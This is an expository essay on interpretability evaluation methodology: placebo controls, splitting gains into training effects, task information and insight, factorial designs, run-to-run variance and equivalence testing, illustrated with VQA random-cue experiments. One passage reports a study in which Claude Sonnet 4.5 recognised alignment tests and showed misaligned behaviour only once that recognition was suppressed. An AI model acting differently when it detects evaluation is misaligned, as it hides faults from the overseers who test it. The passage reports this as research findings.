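# Telling explanation apart from training effects in interpretability evaluations

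## Explanations, training changes and the gains credited to them

Interpretability research tries to explain why machine-learning models behave as they do, and researchers increasingly test its methods by asking whether the explanations improve anything. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) took a model that answers questions about pictures and trained it to rely on the image regions people had marked as relevant. Its accuracy on a difficult test rose from 40.1% to about 48%. Accuracy rose by the same amount when they used random regions instead.

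The improvement was real, but it evidently did not come from knowledge of where people look. The same doubt applies whenever a method that uses explanations makes a model more accurate, helps a second model imitate the first, or helps a person learn. The explanation may have supplied true and useful information, or the procedure around it may have changed the training in a way that would have helped regardless of what the explanation contained.

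The doubt matters more now that the field is adopting practical results as its standard of success. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability work by whether its insights lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of an outside goal such as performance or safety. They add that a demonstrated application is evidence that a finding reflects the model and not an artifact of the analysis. This is true only if a meaningless substitute would have worked less well. Their criteria partly address this by asking researchers to compare against ordinary tools such as prompting, and to check that a finding accounts for the behaviour better than alternatives do. But a method's advantage over prompting can still come from noise.

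### Training, testing and explaining

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the model is shown examples and its weights are adjusted to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would affect the loss most. Language models are first trained at length on general text. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training, usually on one task.

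A model can memorise its training examples, so researchers test it on data held out of training. If that data comes from the same source as the training data, the test can still miss a serious fault. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues cite chest X-ray systems that relied on hospital tags in the image to diagnose pneumonia. This shortcut works as long as the tags keep their meaning, but fails at a new hospital. An out-of-distribution test exposes such a shortcut because its examples differ systematically from the training data. The picture-question experiment uses this kind of test, in which the most common answers to each type of question differ from those in training.

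Regularization is anything in training that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, such as a penalty on large weights or added random noise. It typically lowers accuracy on the training examples and can raise it on new ones. A curriculum is a planned order for training examples, or for lessons when the learner is a person. The usual alternative for models is random order.

Here, an explanation is any output offered as an account of why a model behaves as it does or why an answer is right. The literature mixes these two different senses. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) note that machine learning has no consistent definition of the word, and use it to mean what a person might reply when asked why an example has its label. Such a reply need not describe any model. An interpretability method, by contrast, produces explanations from a model's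 inputs, internals, outputs or training data. These explanations are faithful to the degree that they accurately describe the model's computation, and plausible to the degree that they agree with what people consider good reasons. For example, highlighting "poorly acted" to explain why a model classified a film review as negative is plausible whether or not the model used those words.

Highlights of this sort usually come from feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) ran seven attribution methods on the same review-classifying task and compared the top 10% of words ranked by each. One pair of methods agreed on about half of these words. No other pair agreed on more than 30% (random choice would give 10%), so the seven methods cannot all be faithful accounts of the same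 thing.

An influence score concerns training examples instead of words: it estimates how much one example affected a model's predictions. Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, start from a common version that compares gradients at several saved stages *t* of training:

φ(z, z′) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′)

Here z is the training example, z′ the example being predicted, ℓ the loss, wₜ the weights at stage *t* and ηₜ the training step size at that stage. The score is high when both examples push the weights in the same direction, so that learning from one also reduces the loss on the other. Schoenegger and colleagues average the score over the training set, which gives typical examples high scores and unusual examples low ones.

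### How explanations enter an evaluation

Hase and Bansal sort the uses of explanations in training into targets that a model must reproduce, inputs that it receives, and priors, which constrain what it may learn. Adding data selection, model editing and human learners brings the list to six uses, and each changes something besides the information provided.

The picture-question experiment used explanations as a training target. In the version that Heo and colleagues analyse, a person marks the irrelevant parts of each input with a mask *m*, an attribution method computes importance scores IS(x) for the model as it trains, and the loss gains a penalty wherever the two coincide:

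Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + λ Σ ‖IS(x) ⊙ m‖²

The first term is the ordinary loss on the model's output f(x) and the correct answer y; λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ⊙ multiplies the scores and the mask position by position. Heo and colleagues observed that the penalty also tends to smooth the whole model, which is a form of regularization, because one way to lower the importance of the masked parts is to lower importance everywhere.

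A recent related technique changes the reward in post-training, the late stage at which developers shape a language model's conduct. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use interpretability tools to find concepts that separate preferred from rejected responses in the training data. If a concept is unwanted, they can subtract a score for it from the reward, filter the data, alter the prompt or shift the model's internal activity during training. In a test, they planted traits such as overconfidence in a Llama model by altering the data for 5% of prompts. All four interventions reduced the traits, though filtering was the least reliable for diffuse ones. Targeted removal would produce that drop, but so would any change that weakened the training as a whole, so a fair test also measures what else the model learned.

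Explanations can also be added to the training data as text. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model to rate conversations, once on the ratings alone and once on ratings with written justifications. The justifications lowered the error in all 18 combinations of dataset and rating task, but they also gave the model many more words to predict for every example. Hase and Bansal warn of a different problem when the text is still available at test time, which is that explanations people write freely tend to give away the answer, so the human labellers' work can be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

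Influence scores can also be used to choose or order training data. Orgad and colleagues cite work in robot learning that used them to discard harmful demonstrations and obtained state-of-the-art results from 33% of the original data. Schoenegger and colleagues instead sorted training text by influence and gained up to about 10 percentage points over random order. The effects of choosing and ordering are easy to confuse, because a curriculum that stops early also leaves data out. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) separates them by taking the data a curriculum had used by its best point, shuffling it and training again. The shuffled subset beat random order on the full data, and the ordered subset beat the shuffled one, so both selection and ordering contributed there.

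Explanations are also used to decide where to edit a model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studies the practice of locating a fact inside a language model and then rewriting the weights there. The locating method, causal tracing, runs a prompt, such as one about the city where the Space Needle stands, with noise added to the landmark's name. It then restores the model's original internal activity in one group of layers at a time and records how much of the correct answer's probability returns. The editing method is a powerful optimizer and may succeed in places that the trace did not point to.

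Explanations can be used to teach a learner, who may be a person. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people with no programming background an efficient way of sorting, with and without explanations derived from machine-learned rules. They measured comprehension as accuracy on cases the learners had not seen. Both the explanations and the order of the lessons affected comprehension.

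The learner may also be a student model, trained to predict the outputs of another model, the teacher. Pruthi and colleagues compare the student to an applicant studying a graduate admissions committee's past decisions. If the committee's stated reasons help the applicant predict later decisions, the reasons conveyed something. The researchers train one student with explanations and one without, then compare their simulation accuracy, the share of new cases on which student and teacher agree. Neither student sees explanations at test time, because a worthless explanation could encode the answer, for example by highlighting the first word for "no" and the second for "yes". *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still uses this design, comparing a student trained on a teacher's answers with one trained on both the answers and the explanations. As before, the second student has more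 text to learn from.

Finally, the explanation may come from a tool that was itself trained. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examine verbalizers, which are language models that receive a target model's internal activity and describe it in words. Some verbalizers need no extra training and others are fine-tuned on questions and answers, but all of them have a language model's general knowledge.

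### Three sources of a gain

Insight into a model is true information about how that particular model works. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes an example from Anthropic. The company's existing alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's internal activity, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of roughly 8%. Studying the test questions alone could not have yielded that figure. Treating it as insight assumes that the subtraction acted through test recognition rather than through the general disturbance that any such shift can cause.

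An explanation can contain task information, meaning information about the right answer, whether or not the explanation is true of the model. For example, a radiologist can write that the hospital tag has no bearing on pneumonia without having examined any model, and the note is correct for every model.

A training effect is a change in results caused by altering the order, amount, noise or loss terms of training. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) trained models on problems with step-by-step reasoning attached. Models whose reasoning steps were unrelated to the problem performed about as well as models trained on correct steps, and generalized better to out-of-distribution tasks. Something about training on the extra text helped, other than the correctness of the reasoning. Smoothing is the most likely cause of the gains from random image regions. Quintin, who compiles a roundup of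 alignment papers on the Alignment Forum, guesses that the added penalty makes the model respond less sharply to its input, which matches the side effect that Heo and colleagues saw.

A gain from training on explanations can have several sources. Shah and colleagues found that most kinds of random-word substitute for the justifications also beat training on ratings alone, though the real justifications usually did better still. That further improvement seems to come from the content of the justifications, which was information about the task. Other language models had written them to defend the ratings, and they were about the conversation, never the model being trained.

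### Why the source matters

A gain can be real and useful without being evidence for the explanation offered for it. A company that wants better conversation ratings can adopt the recipe of Shah and colleagues without knowing why it works. The problem arises when someone cites the gain as proof that an explanation is true. Hase, Bansal and colleagues describe this habit in research on model editing, where many papers support a claim about where a model stores information by editing that location and showing that the behaviour changes. In their own experiments the edits worked, but their success was essentially unrelated to where causal tracing had located the fact, so a successful edit was not evidence of where the fact had been stored.

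The source of a gain also determines whether it will carry over to another setting. The radiologist's note should help with any model prone to the same shortcut. Insight into one model may not apply to its successor, which is why Orgad and colleagues want findings tested across architectures and scales. A training effect helps only while the weakness it corrects remains. Shrestha and colleagues found that the methods that had helped on their shifted test lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% on a companion dataset where the usual answers were the same in training and test. If the methods had worked by improving the use of the image, they should have helped on both.

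An auditor who asks what a model knows needs an answer about that model, not just a correct statement about the world. Li and colleagues had a trained verbalizer answer questions, such as which currency a country uses, from the internal activity of a Llama model. It scored 0.64 on average, and so did the same Llama model when given only the input text and the question. With a Ministral model, the text-only version scored 0.68 and the verbalizer 0.61. The verbalizer's answers were often right, but a high score on such questions doesn't show that the tool can reveal what a model is hiding. Orgad and colleagues point out that regulation increasingly requires interpretability, with the EU's AI Act mandating explainability for high-risk systems, while verifying that a model lacks dangerous mechanisms remains largely unsolved.

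Explanation-based methods can also be expensive. Shah and colleagues queried three language models with four prompts each for every conversation and rating task, then had a model merge the twelve resulting explanations into one. Schoenegger and colleagues had to train a complete model in random order before they could compute the scores for their curriculum. Human annotation is even more expensive. The expense is justified if the content of the explanations produces the gain, but much less so if a cheap change to the training works as well. Such a change did work as well in the picture-question case, where Shrestha and colleagues reached 48.9% without any marked regions by adding a loss term that pushes the model's score for every answer, right or wrong, towards zero.

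## How to split a gain into its causes

Shrestha and colleagues could tell that the marked image regions had not produced their gain only because they had also trained a model on random ones. Any such question needs at least three scores from the same test. The baseline score B comes from training without explanations. The placebo score P comes from training with a stand-in that has the same form as the real explanation but lacks its relevant content. E is the score with the real explanation. From these follow three quantities:

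total gain = E − B

content effect = E − P

placebo share = (P − B) / (E − B)

In the picture-question case, P and E were about equal and both well above B, so the content effect was near zero and the placebo share was near 1.

Clinical trials use the same subtractions. *Contextual effects* (Saueressig, Pedder and colleagues, 2024) explains that comparing a treatment with a placebo isolates the treatment's specific effect, while comparing a placebo with no treatment isolates the effect of context, such as the patient's expectations. The untreated group is necessary because some patients recover on their own. A common shortcut leaves out that group and divides the placebo patients' improvement since the start of the trial by the treated patients'. *Placebo response and effect in randomized clinical trials* (Hafliðadóttir, Juhl and colleagues, 2021) applied this shortcut to 186 trials and attributed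 54% of the overall treatment effect to context. Saueressig and colleagues reject the method because improvement since the start of a trial includes natural recovery.

The same mistake is easy to make with models. In an invented example, a model scores 20% before fine-tuning, 60% after training on answers alone, 62% with placebo explanations and 70% with real ones. Measured from the answers-only score, the placebo accounts for 2 of the 10 points gained, or 20%. Measured from the score before fine-tuning, it would seem to account for 42 of 50 points, or 84%, because that figure includes the 40 points the model gained from the answers alone.

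Training can also change B. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training models to behave as their own explanations say they will. After this training, an outside predictor that never saw the explanations predicted the models' behavior with 78.5% accuracy, up from 73.0%. The measured benefit of the explanations fell, partly because they had less room to improve the predictions. B and E therefore have to be measured on the same model, and a smaller gain after such training doesn't by itself mean that the explanations got worse.

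### When the placebo share misleads

The placebo share divides by the total gain, so it is unstable when that gain is small or noisy. On a task of judging the size of a model's error, *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports an accuracy of 45.0% without a written explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with one written for a different case. These figures give a placebo share of 28%, but the three accuracies were statistically indistinguishable, so the results don't establish a gain to split.

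Epidemiologists have long used a similar ratio in causal mediation analysis. The "proportion mediated" is the share of an effect that passes through an intermediate cause. A scoping review, *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, advises against reporting it for samples under 500, for values below zero or above one, and for effects too small to matter. When the effect is small, the estimate can be very imprecise. *Association between life's crucial 9 and sarcopenia*, a study of cardiovascular health and muscle loss, reports a proportion mediated of 48.5% with a 95% interval from −429% to 776%. In the simulations of *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models*, the ratio could still be badly biased with 1,000 participants if the effect that bypassed the intermediate cause was small.

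A ceiling on the metric distorts the share in another way. If the baseline scored 80%, the placebo 97% and the real explanation 98%, the placebo share would be 94%, even though the real explanation removed a third of the errors the placebo left. On the log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the share would be 83%. Neither figure is the true one, because the share depends on the scale, and heavily so near a ceiling.

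*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its answer to a slightly altered question. The paper corrects for ceilings by dividing the gain by the room available, (E − B)/(1 − B). This makes gains comparable across tasks with different baselines, but it leaves the placebo share unchanged, because the placebo gain and the full gain are both divided by 1 − B. The real ceiling may also be lower than 100%. Qwen3-32B, one of the models tested, answered so inconsistently that a predictor given its most likely answer to every question could have achieved only 77.8% of the nominal room for improvement.

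A finer metric is often the better remedy. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) switched off, one at a time, the attention heads that a language model uses to pass information between words. The model scored 99.5% on a copying task and 0% on arithmetic. Accuracy could not fall further on arithmetic, and on copying it could miss a drop in confidence that didn't change the model's answer. The log-probability of the correct answer still changed on both tasks.

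### A ladder of controls

How informative a placebo share is depends on the placebo. Each comparison condition below holds something different constant and leaves some explanations of the remaining gain open.

| Comparison condition | What it has in common with the real method | What could still produce the remaining gain |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Examples and answers | Any change to the training, task information, insight |
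| No explanation, same compute and tokens | Also the amount of training | Added noise or loss terms, task information, insight |
| Random content | Also the form of the explanation | Anything that the real explanations contain |
| Real explanations shuffled across examples | Also their style, vocabulary and general facts | Information about the particular example |
| Another model's explanation of the same answer | Also plausible reasons for that answer | Insight into this model, or better writing |
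| A cheap score that never looked at the model | The use made of the score, such as sorting or selecting data | Insight, or a better reading of the data |

It is hard to match compute between a model trained with explanations and one trained on answers alone. If each example comes with a hundred words of explanation, the answer-only model can see the same number of examples or the same number of words, but not both. Matching the number of words means repeating the examples many times, which can lead to memorisation. It is safest to run both versions. Training each model until its score stops improving doesn't equalise compute either. In *Beyond Shallow Heuristics* (Toborek, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a study of ordered training text, the best curriculum took about 17% more updates than the random-order baseline before training stopped.

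Depending on the form of the explanation, random content can be random highlights, random words, or random scores for sorting the data. A single random draw can be lucky or unlucky, so it is better to take many. Huang compared the five most important heads with 1,000 random sets of five, and with 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers of the model. Switching off the chosen heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, against 0.029 for the random sets and 0.051 for the layer-matched ones, and none of the random sets lowered it as much. Huang chose the heads on one half of the examples and measured their effect on the other, so that the chosen set would not benefit from having been picked for its score. Taking many draws is practical when they need no new training, but when each one requires a training run, only a handful may be feasible.

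A random control should also match the real method on obvious features. For example, Ai and colleagues kept the lessons the same when they varied the explanations. With influence scores, the obvious features are length and source. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (Su, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) used influence scores to pick 1,000 training examples for a mathematics test from a pool of mathematics problems and general instructions. The top-scoring examples were all mathematics problems, and training on them gave a result 13 points below random selection. Selecting by nearly the same scores, but with quotas for source and length, beat random selection by 12 points. Much of the outcome depended on the mix of examples, so the paper's controls included a random selection with the same spread of lengths as the top-scoring set.

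Shuffling keeps the real explanations but reassigns them to different examples, usually with a derangement, which is a rearrangement that leaves nothing in its original place. If the shuffled set does as well as the real one, the benefit came from the explanations' general vocabulary or from facts that apply to every case. A shuffle across the whole dataset will often attach an argument for "yes" to an example whose answer is "no". Shuffling only among examples with the same answer avoids this contradiction, but the shuffled explanations still carry information about the answer.

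### From content to insight

Beating a random placebo establishes that the content of the explanations matters. It does not establish that the content is about the model. Suppose for simplicity that the total gain is a sum of three parts,

E − B = T + K + I

where T is the training effect, K the contribution of task information and I that of insight into the model. A random placebo reproduces T and nothing else, so E − P equals K + I. The radiologist's note about hospital tags would beat random words by a wide margin, with I equal to zero.

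Separating K from I requires a placebo that contains good task information but was produced without access to the model, such as another model's explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the model's own explanations achieved 35.9% of the possible improvement in prediction and the replacements achieved 31.7%, a placebo share of about 88%. In the other four families the share was between 91% and 95%. The model's own explanations kept an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero in every family. Only about a tenth of the benefit therefore requires the model's own account, so comparing these explanations only with no explanation would overstate how much information they contain about the model.

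That tenth may be too low or too high. Models trained on similar text may share reasons, in which case another model's explanation would contain some true information about a model it never examined, making the estimate too low. The other model's explanation may also be worse written, which would make the estimate too high. Mayne and colleagues limited this second problem by using only the three strongest models of each family. Also, a model that reasons before answering can report from its written reasoning instead of from any deeper self-knowledge, although the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason this way.

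A model trained to explain itself may also improve simply because its behaviour has become easier to describe. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) checked for this by testing external explainers on the original and trained models. They scored 78.5% on both, so the behaviour had not become easier to learn. The trained model explained itself better than the external explainer could, and that advantage must have had another cause.

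For influence scores, the equivalent control is a measure that takes little compute and uses only the data, such as BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores two texts only on the words they share. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) tested how relevant a few selected training examples were to a model's output. The examples with the highest BM25 scores passed the threshold for relevance, while every selection of the same size based on gradient influence fell short. If an influence method beats random selection but loses to word overlap, the result gives no reason to think that looking inside the model was worthwhile.

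How well the effects of task information and insight into the model can be told apart also depends on what the test measures. True task information always improves accuracy on the task, but insight may not. If the test is to predict what the model will do, the two effects can be distinguished on questions the model gets wrong, because the right answer is a bad prediction there. Results for those questions can be reported separately without extra testing.

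### Placebos with effects of their own

Splitting a gain this way assumes that the placebo does only what the real explanation would have done without its content. Random highlights can violate this assumption because they add noise that may differ from the noise in real highlights. People tend to highlight one compact patch, so scattering the same number of pixels over the image produces a different penalty with a different strength. The placebo may then help through regularization while the real explanation helps through its content, and both may reach the same score. A placebo share of 1 therefore doesn't rule out useful explanations. One reasonable test is to combine the real explanation with an ordinary regularizer. If the content contributes something separate, the combination should beat the regularizer alone.

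Some placebos leak the answer. Explanations shuffled within a class do so by design, and random text can do so by accident if it matches the original explanation's length and explanations for one answer are usually longer. A model given only the placebo should predict the answer no better than chance.

Other placebos do harm. Suppose the baseline score is 60%, the score with a misleading placebo is 52%, and the score with the real explanation is 61%. The content effect is 9 points, but the total gain is only 1, because the placebo lowered the score by 8. The placebo share is −8, which is meaningless as a share but shows that the placebo did harm. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) raises this possibility for chess learners, who did worse with empty explanations than with usable advice. Without a no-explanation condition, researchers cannot tell whether the real explanation helped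 or the placebo did harm.

People also react to the idea of being helped. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), participants performed better and faster when they believed a sham AI system was assisting them, even after the researchers had told them to expect poor performance. Saueressig and colleagues warn that people in the no-treatment group, who know they are getting nothing, may become discouraged or look for help elsewhere. Discouragement would lower B and make the placebo look stronger than it is, and outside help would do the opposite.

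### Varying two things at once

Adding T, K and I also assumes that the parts do not affect one another. Saueressig and colleagues recommend keeping that assumption in medicine unless there is real evidence against it. In machine learning, researchers can often test it with a factorial design, which runs every combination of the factors. The following accuracies are invented for an example in which the factors are the order of the training examples and the presence of explanations.

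| Invented accuracies | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 60% | 61% |
| Curriculum | 66% | 70% |

A paper that reported only the extreme cells would announce that explanations delivered through a curriculum add 10 points, and readers would probably credit the explanations. With all four cells, the explanation adds 1 point in random order and 4 points in the curriculum. Its main effect is the average, 2.5 points. The main effect of order is the average of 6 and 9, or 7.5 points. The interaction is the amount by which one factor changes the effect of the other:

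70 − 66 − 61 + 60 = 3 points

So of the 10 points, 6 came from order alone, 1 from explanations alone and 3 from having both.

Ablation studies, which remove or replace one component at a time, do not recover this. Removing the explanations from the full method reduces the gain by 4 points, and removing the curriculum reduces it by 9. These add up to 13 points, more than the total gain of 10, because the interaction is counted twice. Adding each component to the baseline on its own accounts for only 7 points. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) notes that two components may help only in combination, in which case changing either one alone does not reveal the benefit. Ablations are still useful, and *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends swapping a component for a simpler one as well as deleting it. A placebo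 is a swap of this kind.

Factorial designs grow quickly. Four factors with two settings each make 16 cells, and each cell needs several training runs. The simulator study used a carefully chosen half of the 16, which separates main effects from interactions between pairs of factors but cannot separate some of those interactions from each other. To test whether explanations and ordering depend on each other, an experiment needs all four combinations of those two factors.

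Whether two changes interact also depends on the scale of measurement, as *CONCORD-Rec* (2026) notes in describing a factorial test of its three components. If two changes each halve the error rate, a baseline with 90% accuracy rises to 95% with either one and to 97.5% with both. The interaction is −2.5 percentage points, which makes the changes look as if they interfere with each other, but there is no interaction when the gains are measured as proportional reductions in error. The study also gives each of its eight cells the same training budget; otherwise, the cell with the most components would usually also get the most training.

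### Runs, seeds and tuning

Every score so far is an average over training runs, and results vary between runs even when only the seed changes. The seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats this variation as a control condition because it gives the spread of results "produced by doing nothing at all". On a 1,000-question benchmark, the usual margin of error for the choice of questions was ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. Su and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 4.3 points when they retrained on the same selected data.

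The unit of replication is therefore the training run. Testing one model with explanations and one without on 10,000 questions gives a precise comparison of two models, and very little information about the two methods. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, write the variance of the difference between two averages, for methods that vary equally, as

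2(σ² + v)/n

where σ² is the variance between runs, v the variance from sampling test items and n the number of runs per method. A larger test set shrinks v. Only more runs reduce the part due to σ². In their simulations, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the variation between runs contained the true difference only about 53% of the time when that variation was large, and adding runs did not help, because the method of calculation still left it out.

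The number of runs needed depends on the task. Across 25 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their pretraining seed, Knopov and Shvai report a standard deviation of 0.2 points on one language task, 0.5 on another and 6.1 on a third. Interactions need more runs than main effects. With five runs in each cell of the invented table and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% interval for the explanation's main effect is about 1.1 to 3.9 points. The interval for the interaction is twice as wide, at about 0.2 to 5.8 points.

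Pairing runs by seed can recover some precision. If the real and placebo conditions share a seed, so that they start from the same weights and see the data in the same order, the researcher can analyse the difference between their scores for each seed. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) bases its protocol for small improvements on such differences. Pairing helps only to the extent that the shared seed raises or lowers both scores together, so a method that changes the data order loses some of the benefit.

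Tuning can also produce false gains. Hyperparameters are the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the step size or the strength λ of an explanation penalty. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) found that the choice of hyperparameters markedly affects results, as do the initial weights and the sampling of data. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings for the new method, reports the best score and runs the baseline once. Even if the settings make no difference, the best of 20 runs will on average score almost 1.9 standard deviations above a typical run. With the standard deviation of 4.3 points from Su and colleagues, that is a false gain of 8 points. Researchers can avoid this by giving every condition the same number of trials, choosing settings on separate validation data and then training afresh with new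 seeds. The placebo should also be tuned separately, because the best λ for real highlights may be a poor one for random highlights.

### Showing that two conditions are equal

When a placebo performs as well as the real explanation, a finding of "no significant difference" does not show that the explanation's content is irrelevant. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the true difference were zero, and with two or three noisy runs almost nothing would be surprising. A weaker experiment is therefore more likely to find no significant difference even when the content matters.

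Before an experiment that uses an equivalence test, the researcher chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least δ in either direction, rather than zero as in an ordinary significance test. In the standard procedure, called TOST (two one-sided tests), one test has to reject a difference of −δ or lower and the other a difference of +δ or higher. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

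In a placebo comparison, it makes sense to set the margin as a fraction of the total gain. If explanations raised accuracy by 8 points, one might decide that a content effect under 2 points is negligible. An interval for E − P from −0.9 to 1.5 would then establish equivalence and a placebo share of at least 75%, provided the 8-point gain is well measured. An interval from −3 to 3.6 would be inconclusive. An interval from 0.3 to 1.5 would mean that the content has a real effect that is too small to matter.

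Knopov and Shvai began from a comparison of this kind. Two training methods, with two runs each, differed by 0.0056 on a scale from 0 to 1, well inside a margin of 0.01. The 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043, so the data were compatible with equality and with a sizeable advantage for either method. The experiment had almost no chance of a clear answer: with that much variation, two runs per method would certify equivalence about 3% of the time even if the methods were identical. Their approximate formula for the number of runs per method is

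n ≥ 2s² (z₁₋α + z₍₁₊π₎/₂)² / δ²

where s is the standard deviation between runs, α the error level, π the desired chance of success and z a quantile of the normal distribution. For α = 5% and π = 80% the squared bracket is about 8.6. A margin as wide as one standard deviation thus takes nearly 20 runs per method, and halving the margin quadruples the number. With a small-sample correction, their own case needed 12 runs if the methods were exactly equal, and about 42 if the true difference was the 0.0056 they had observed. On the most erratic of the three BERT tasks, a margin of one point would take 636.

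To estimate s, Knopov and Shvai recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method, but pilots this small often underestimate how many runs are needed. When they drew five-run pilots from a public collection of 1,000 trained networks, two-thirds of the pilots gave too low a number, partly because a small sample usually misses the occasional run that goes badly. Planning with an upper confidence bound on the pilot's variance corrected most of this but required more training.

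Whether two designs count as equivalent also depends on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of model designs and finds five equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in the loss and all ten at 0.03. A researcher who chooses the margin after seeing the results can reach whichever conclusion they prefer, so the margin needs a justification from outside the comparison. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), for example, sets its margin at twice a tolerance it had already measured for another purpose.

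## Random and irrelevant explanations in image question answering

The experiment with random image regions has been our example of a placebo share near 1. It covered only two training methods on one benchmark, and later researchers have tested how far the result generalizes.

### The task and the two methods

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question about it and chooses an answer from a fixed list. Shrestha and colleagues used UpDn, a 2018 model that relies on an object detector. The detector picks out regions that may contain objects and describes each with a vector, a list of numbers. UpDn weights these vectors based on the question and scores each possible answer.

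Some answers are so common for their type of question that a model can score well while ignoring the image. The VQA-CPv2 benchmark, the shifted test mentioned earlier, tests for this by redistributing the questions of an older dataset, VQAv2, so that the common answers differ between training and test. For example, "no" is the more common answer to yes/no questions in training, and "yes" is more common in the test. UpDn answered 84.0% of the training questions correctly but only 40.1% of the test questions. On VQAv2, where the answer frequencies stay the same, it scored 83.4% in training and 64.4% in the test.

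HINT (Human Importance Aware Network Tuning), which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2019, and SCR (Self-Critical Reasoning), which Wu and Mooney introduced the same year, try to make UpDn use the image. Both calculate how sensitive an answer is to each region:

S(a, vᵢ) = Σₖ ∂P(a) / ∂vᵢₖ

Here P(a) is the probability of answer *a* for this image and question, and vᵢₖ is the *k*-th number in the description of region *i*. For each pair of regions, HINT adds a penalty to the loss when their sensitivities for the correct answer are in the opposite order from the importance people gave them. SCR only divides the regions into important and unimportant. It adds one penalty when an unimportant region has a higher sensitivity for the correct answer than an important one, and another when the region with the most influence on the correct answer has more influence on a wrong answer.

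People supplied the importance scores, or cues. For HINT, they used a mouse to uncover the parts of a blurred image they needed to answer the question. The resulting maps exist for 9% of VQA-CPv2. For SCR, Shrestha and colleagues took the cues from people's written explanations. The published accuracies on the VQA-CPv2 test were 46.7% for HINT and 49.5% for SCR.

### Human, inverted and random cues

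Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned a trained UpDn model with each method on four versions of the cues, and averaged five runs per version. The first version used the human scores. The second replaced each score *s* with 1 − *s*, so that the loss favoured the regions people had considered irrelevant. The third used random scores that stayed fixed throughout training, and the fourth used new random scores in every epoch (a full pass through the data).

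| Accuracy on VQA-CPv2 (%) | HINT, training | HINT, test | SCR, training | SCR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cues (UpDn) | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 |
| Human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| Inverted cues | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
| Random cues, fixed | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Random cues, redrawn every epoch | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

The placebo share for HINT is 98% with inverted cues and 99% with random ones. For SCR it is 100% or 101%. Inverted cues are a more demanding test than random ones, because random scores sometimes favour the right region by chance. If HINT had worked by directing the model to relevant regions, directing it away from them should have lowered accuracy.

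Accuracy on the training questions fell by 8 to 14 points in every version. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the added losses disturb what the model has learned about common answers, which is useful on VQA-CPv2 because those answers are no longer common in the test. The results for each type of answer support them:

| Test accuracy by answer type (%) | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
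| No cues (UpDn) | 41.1 | 12.0 | 47.2 |
| HINT, human cues | 65.2 | 13.8 | 47.5 |
| HINT, fixed random cues | 66.9 | 13.8 | 46.9 |
| SCR, human cues | 70.3 | 11.5 | 48.0 |
| SCR, fixed random cues | 74.7 | 12.2 | 45.1 |
| Cue-free regularizer | 69.8 | 11.3 | 47.8 |

UpDn scored below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes/no questions, as it would if it had learned to say "no". Nearly all of the improvement came from these questions. Scores barely improved on counting questions, which are hard to answer without finding the objects.

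In the table, human-cued SCR did 4.4 points worse than random-cued SCR on yes/no questions and 2.9 points better on "other" questions, differences that cancelled out in the overall scores. The content of the cues may have had some effect, but it is more likely that random cues did extra damage on "other" questions and human cues did not, because the cue-free regularizer in the last row had almost the same results as human-cued SCR on every type of question.

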